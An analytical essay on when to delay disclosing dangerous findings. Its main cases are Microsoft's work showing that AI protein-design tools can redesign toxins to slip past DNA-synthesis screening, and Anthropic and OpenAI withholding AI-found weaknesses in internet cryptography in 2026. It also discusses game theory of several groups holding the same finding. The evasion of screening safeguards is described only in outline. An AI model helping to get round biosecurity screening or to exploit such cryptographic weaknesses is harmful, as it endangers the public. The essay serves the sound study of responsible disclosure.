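The best-documented delay of this kind for an AI finding began at Microsoft in autumn 2023. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous proteins. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software often missed them. They had worked entirely on computers, so nobody knew whether the redesigned proteins would still be toxic.

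Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided whom to tell. Jacob Beal, a scientist at a company that makes screening software, asked how dangerous the information was and who could safely have it. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told. This is a sensible way to keep λ low, since telling people who could quickly rediscover a weakness adds little risk, and they are often the people who can fix it.

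The team told two large DNA suppliers, whose own software missed the redesigned sequences, and then a few trusted contacts, including some in government. It spent ten months confidentially testing the software and building fixes. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, DNA companies around the world received the fixes.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as publication. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz calls the work a two-year confidential project and says the team held back public disclosure until the protections were widely adopted. The full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. But Microsoft Research lists a December 2024 preprint by the same team, *Toward AI-Resilient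 Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The public learned of the problem after about 14 months and got the full account after nearly two years.

The repairs greatly improved detection, but Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the repaired software still missed about 3% of the variants. A 2026 follow-up by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that the repaired tools held up well in harder tests, but warned that better design tools could eventually defeat them. Some suppliers may not screen carefully. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) says that most screening is still voluntary and that standards vary between companies.

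The delay looks justified under the rule. The team had named the people who would build the defence, and those people finished in ten months, which gives a μ of about 1.2 a year. An expert could probably have rediscovered the weakness easily, since the tools were public, but the relevant rate is how often someone hostile would have tried. At a news briefing that Science News covered, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the two suppliers, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. If a hostile finder would have appeared once in five years, the repair had about an 86% chance of being ready first. The once-in-five-years rate is a guess, and nobody can rule out that a more secretive group noticed the weakness too.

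The case for holding back the whole paper for another ten months after the preprint is harder to judge, because peer review may account for much of that time.

The team still had to decide what to do with the sensitive data and code. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted more restraint. The team published the paper and placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

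IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access must state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign agreements that include a confidentiality requirement. Microsoft also funded an endowment to keep the system running and arranged for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS closes.

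Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement. The rules also allow IBBIS to declassify material once the risk has subsided, so publishing the paper still left the option of releasing the withheld material later.

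## What changes when several groups hold the same finding?

Microsoft's team could choose when to publish because, as far as anyone knows, no other group held its finding. When several groups hold the same finding, any of them can publish it, and once one does, they all lose the option to delay.

Nuclear physicists faced this problem in early 1939. Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in the United States and France to keep quiet about evidence that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in *Nature* that spring. The American groups then published too, since withholding their results would have kept little secret.

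### The most optimistic group decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several groups all want what is best for everyone, and each can take the same action on its own judgment. The action goes ahead if even one group favors it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic group, which is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

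Suppose five groups hold a harmful finding, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 67%. With two groups it would be 36%, and with ten, 89%. These figures assume the groups err independently. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 20%.

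The curse can eliminate the value of waiting for a test. Suppose five laboratories have discovered the chatbot trick, and each spends a year on its own imperfect test, which is as accurate as the one in the earlier example. The table compares rules for how many tests the finding must pass before anyone publishes. The values exclude the loss from delay.

| Rule | Harmless findings published | Harmful findings published | Value |
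|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, one test | 90% | 40% | 4.80 |
| Five laboratories, any one may publish | Almost 100% | 92% | 2.47 |
| Three of the five must pass it | 99% | 32% | 6.03 |
| Four of the five must pass it | 92% | 9% | 6.83 |
| All five must pass it | 59% | 1% | 4.66 |

If any laboratory may publish alone, having five laboratories run tests is much worse than having one. The 15% loss from a year's delay would reduce the value of waiting from 2.47 to 2.10, barely more than the value of 2 from publishing today. With a sixth laboratory, waiting would be worse than publishing today.

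### How many should have to agree?

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages groups from acting alone, and describe three ways to follow it.

The groups can pool their evidence. In the example, five laboratories that compared results would publish if the finding had passed at least four tests, and this rule is worth 6.83. But groups can pool evidence only if they know about each other, and every conversation is another chance for a leak.

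A group that can't talk to the others can still draw conclusions from their silence. If a laboratory's own test passes the trick, the chance of harm falls from 20% to 10%, and the laboratory would normally publish. If it knows that another laboratory tested the trick and decided against publishing, the chance rises to 40%, well above the 25% limit. If four others decided against it, the chance is 99%. This reasoning works only if the others have finished their tests and stayed silent because of what they found, rather than for commercial reasons.

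The third way is to defer to a vote or an institution, even when one disagrees. American physicists did something like this in 1940, when journals began sending papers on nuclear fission to a committee that could ask the journals to delay publication.

Conformity can suppress useful work. If all five laboratories have to agree, the most cautious one decides, and 41% of the harmless findings are never published. This rule is worth slightly less than one laboratory acting alone on one test. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg acknowledge that people who acted alone may have done good in the past by counteracting too much conformity. The table suggests that the groups should share evidence and require broad agreement, but should not give each member a veto. The best number of groups to require depends on the accuracy of the tests and the size of the possible harm.

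### Racing a rival, or waiting for one

Even groups that agree about the danger may publish too early because they want to be first. In *Option Exercise Games* (2002), Steven Grenadier modeled companies that can each add capacity in a market with fluctuating demand. A monopolist waits until demand is well above the break-even level for building. Companies with rivals build sooner, because a rival's new capacity lowers the price for everyone. As the number of rivals grows, the value of waiting shrinks toward zero. Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen pointed out in 2009 that Grenadier had not let companies react to each other's moves. When they allowed such reactions, they found an equilibrium in which waiting has no value.

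Competition can also cause delay. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), Helen Weeds modeled two companies that could each start research toward a patent only one could win. Under some conditions, one company moves early to get ahead of the other, but under others both wait longer than a single company would, because each knows that starting would set off a race. An AI laboratory might similarly keep quiet about a weakness in a cipher because announcing it would prompt competitors to look for it.

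Suppose two laboratories hold the chatbot trick and share one imperfect test, and each values the credit for publishing first at *c*, in addition to the public benefit. If both wait, the public value is 4.08 and each has a 40% chance of the credit, because the test passes 80% of findings and each laboratory is equally likely to be first. A laboratory that publishes today gets 2 + *c*. If it trusts the other to wait, it therefore gains by publishing early only if *c* is above about 3.5.

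But a laboratory that expects the other to publish today should publish too, even if *c* is tiny, because waiting would prevent nothing and lose the credit. If *c* is below 3.5, laboratories that trust each other will wait, while those that don't may both publish. If *c* is above 3.5, getting them to wait requires a penalty for breaking the agreement or a way to share the credit.

The business models are better at predicting what laboratories will do than at showing what they should do. A company loses profit when a rival enters its market, but a rival's publication may not change the social value of a finding. If it doesn't, R equals V0 in the rule with λ and R, and the risk that a rival will publish first gives society no reason to hurry.

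### Two laboratories find weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, two competitors, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, published a joint statement about their tests of unreleased models, disclosing that each had been holding a dangerous finding. In the preceding months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed.

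The two companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They made this public only after several days of official warnings and rumors.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic published theoretical attacks on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. |
| 2 December | The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. Eight technology companies supported the government's advice. |
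| 3 December | The standards agency NIST said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier deadlines for abandoning older ones. |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had made the undisclosed discoveries. |

Anthropic's work of 30 November caused some confusion, but the companies said it was unrelated to the withheld weaknesses. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography, but called for a fast upgrade of the country's digital infrastructure.

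OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms or describe how strong the attacks were. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and to move critical systems sooner.

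The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weakness, which matters for estimating how long it will stay secret. If it was the same one, the discovery dates would give at least one measurement of the rediscovery rate λ, as the two attacks on HAWK did. If they found different weaknesses, there are at least two secrets to protect. Because the companies withheld the dates, neither can claim to have been first, which removes some of the credit that might tempt one of them to publish without the other.

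### Reading the advice for clues

Cryptographers began working out the target within hours of the NSA's announcement. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) noted that the algorithms the agency told operators to look for included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones. That covered P-256, a smaller and very widely used curve. The agency accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. Valsorda concluded that someone had probably broken or seriously weakened 256-bit elliptic curves. He also inferred that the attack needs no quantum computer, because the news came from AI companies and the agencies mentioned no great progress in quantum hardware.

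Ryan Hurst, another security specialist, was less sure. He pointed out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with large keys, so the agency might have written the same list with or without a new attack. This is a good objection, because an observation is evidence for a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false.

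Other hints pointed toward elliptic curves, but most came from people who could not show their evidence. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He added that cryptographers call a cipher broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the attack. For example, attacking P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁸ steps would be about a million times faster but still far too slow to be practical.

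Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed that the government or the companies had briefed Cloudflare. In remarks quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), he called the matter urgent and told people to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, but Valsorda thought RSA might be good enough for now. An operator who cannot install post-quantum signatures for several months needs to know which of them is right.

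Advice on what to replace usually reveals something about what is weak. Here, the officials and companies may have gained little by leaving out the algorithm's name, since readers had a plausible guess the same day. Withholding the method may have helped more, because knowing that P-256 is vulnerable does not show anyone how to attack it, though it may help capable groups decide where to search, as Gidney argued about Google's quantum circuits.

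The missing details also made the warning harder to interpret. Without them, rumors spread of an imminent collapse in internet and banking security, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrency prices plunged and shares in security companies soared. Its title came from a US official, who also assured people that they did not need to hoard food.

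Google had avoided some of this confusion in March by publishing estimates of how large a quantum computer its attack would need. OpenAI and Anthropic could have given a rough range for how much computing theirs would need, if they judged that the number would not help attackers much. Their statement also contained no zero-knowledge proof or cryptographic commitment, so outsiders had to rely on the companies and on governments that had heard from them. One was Britain, whose National Cyber Security Centre had been briefed by the NSA. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

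### What a shared delay adds

If the groups known to hold a finding agree to wait, it can still get out through leaks or through unknown groups that find it too. Suppose one laboratory would otherwise publish at a rate of 1 per year, and leaks and unknown finders add another 1. An agreement to wait cuts the total rate, λ, from 2 to 1 and raises the chance that the finding stays secret for six months from 37% to 61%. If leaks and unknown finders add 5 per year instead, the agreement raises that chance only from 5% to 8%.

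Nobody outside the companies has the evidence to judge which case is closer to the truth. The two companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Schneier expected a halt to cryptography research at OpenAI to help for only a few months, until openly available models caught up. His estimate is a guess, and a model with similar general ability might still need a lot of computing power, or luck, to find the same weakness.

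The case for delay also depends on how much protection users can get in the time available. Suppose a hostile group would independently find a usable attack at a rate of 0.5 per year. The chance that no hostile group has found one would then be 75% at the end of June 2027, the companies' own deadline, but only 13% at the end of 2030, the federal deadline for switching the most sensitive systems to post-quantum encryption. Migrating faster therefore helps much more than promising to stay silent for years.

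A secret warning can also come too late for some information. The NSA has said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data they hope to decrypt later. Switching algorithms cannot protect messages that have already been recorded. If an organization would have switched in the summer but did not hear about the weakness until December, it may have exposed several more months of messages.

It is unclear whether the companies could have warned people that early. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government began talking in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. But they could have made that progress before confirming any weakness, and they have not revealed when they found the weaknesses.

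### Pausing the search

Several reports describe an attempt to delay the research as well as its publication. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) states that Reuters confirmed all three had. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed accounts of such a request.

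OpenAI had apparently imposed its own limits before the public warnings. *The Information* reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. He feared a breakthrough could "melt the internet", as quoted in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026).

Unlike withholding a finished result, a pause stops the companies from creating new secrets that someone could steal. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared theft by China. But the pause also stops the companies from learning how serious the known weaknesses are and whether the replacements have weaknesses too. This lowers the learning rate *a* while hostile groups elsewhere continue searching.

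OpenAI and Anthropic defended such research in their joint statement, even though they were restricting some of it. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that systems become trusted by surviving attempts to break them. They cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), an essay by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that had appeared the day before. By their account, she argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

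### Who heard, and who did not

The US government, Britain's cybersecurity agency and Cloudflare knew about the weaknesses before the public did. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understood that the people who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Academic cryptographers had mostly stayed silent in public. NIST's short statement of 3 December named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures.

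Smaller organizations have the hardest job, because they have to replace the same cryptography without a briefing. Soghoian worried that panic would push them to migrate in a rush, without years of planning and testing, and that this could take down important systems. A public schedule listing which systems to change first, and how long each could safely wait, would reduce this danger without revealing the attack.

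The restrictions may also make it harder for outsiders to help. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, wrote on 8 December that AI models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research they would have helped with weeks earlier. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had just forbidden customers, even those in its program for verified security researchers, to use its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company conceded that the new safeguards might block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and some number theory.

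Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That percentage is a poor measure of the harm, because few people use a chatbot to study ciphers, and those who do include many of the people who would test replacements for the weak algorithms. Within days of the announcement, Grubbs predicted that the restrictions could stifle independent cryptography. Companies could still prevent this by giving qualified outsiders access.

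### What a government gains from knowing first

Officials who learn of a weakness early can protect military and government systems, prepare guidance, and warn allies. They can also ask other companies whether they have found the same thing, a question competitors may be reluctant to ask each other. In principle, this lets a government combine evidence from groups that would otherwise each decide alone.

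But the NSA also breaks codes, so it may gain from a secret weakness while everyone else remains exposed. It therefore has its own reasons to prefer delay when it advises on publication, much like the product division that wanted to keep the chatbot trick secret. Grubbs cites a Reuters report that the agency was considering privileged access to new discoveries and security clearances for people doing sensitive AI-assisted research. The NSA replied that it was working with the laboratories to protect them from foreign spies and did not want to slow technological progress.

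The public evidence so far does not show that the agency delayed the warning so it could exploit the weaknesses. VandeHei reported that the agency issued its advice sooner than the companies had expected, which suggests the opposite. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses. Soghoian pointed out that if it did, an earlier warning could have avoided a hurried and expensive migration.

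The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it knows about. Soghoian argues that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions. For a finding that several companies hold, the group making the decision could include NIST and independent cryptographers. It could set a date for publishing the algorithm names and a later one for reconsidering whether to publish the methods.
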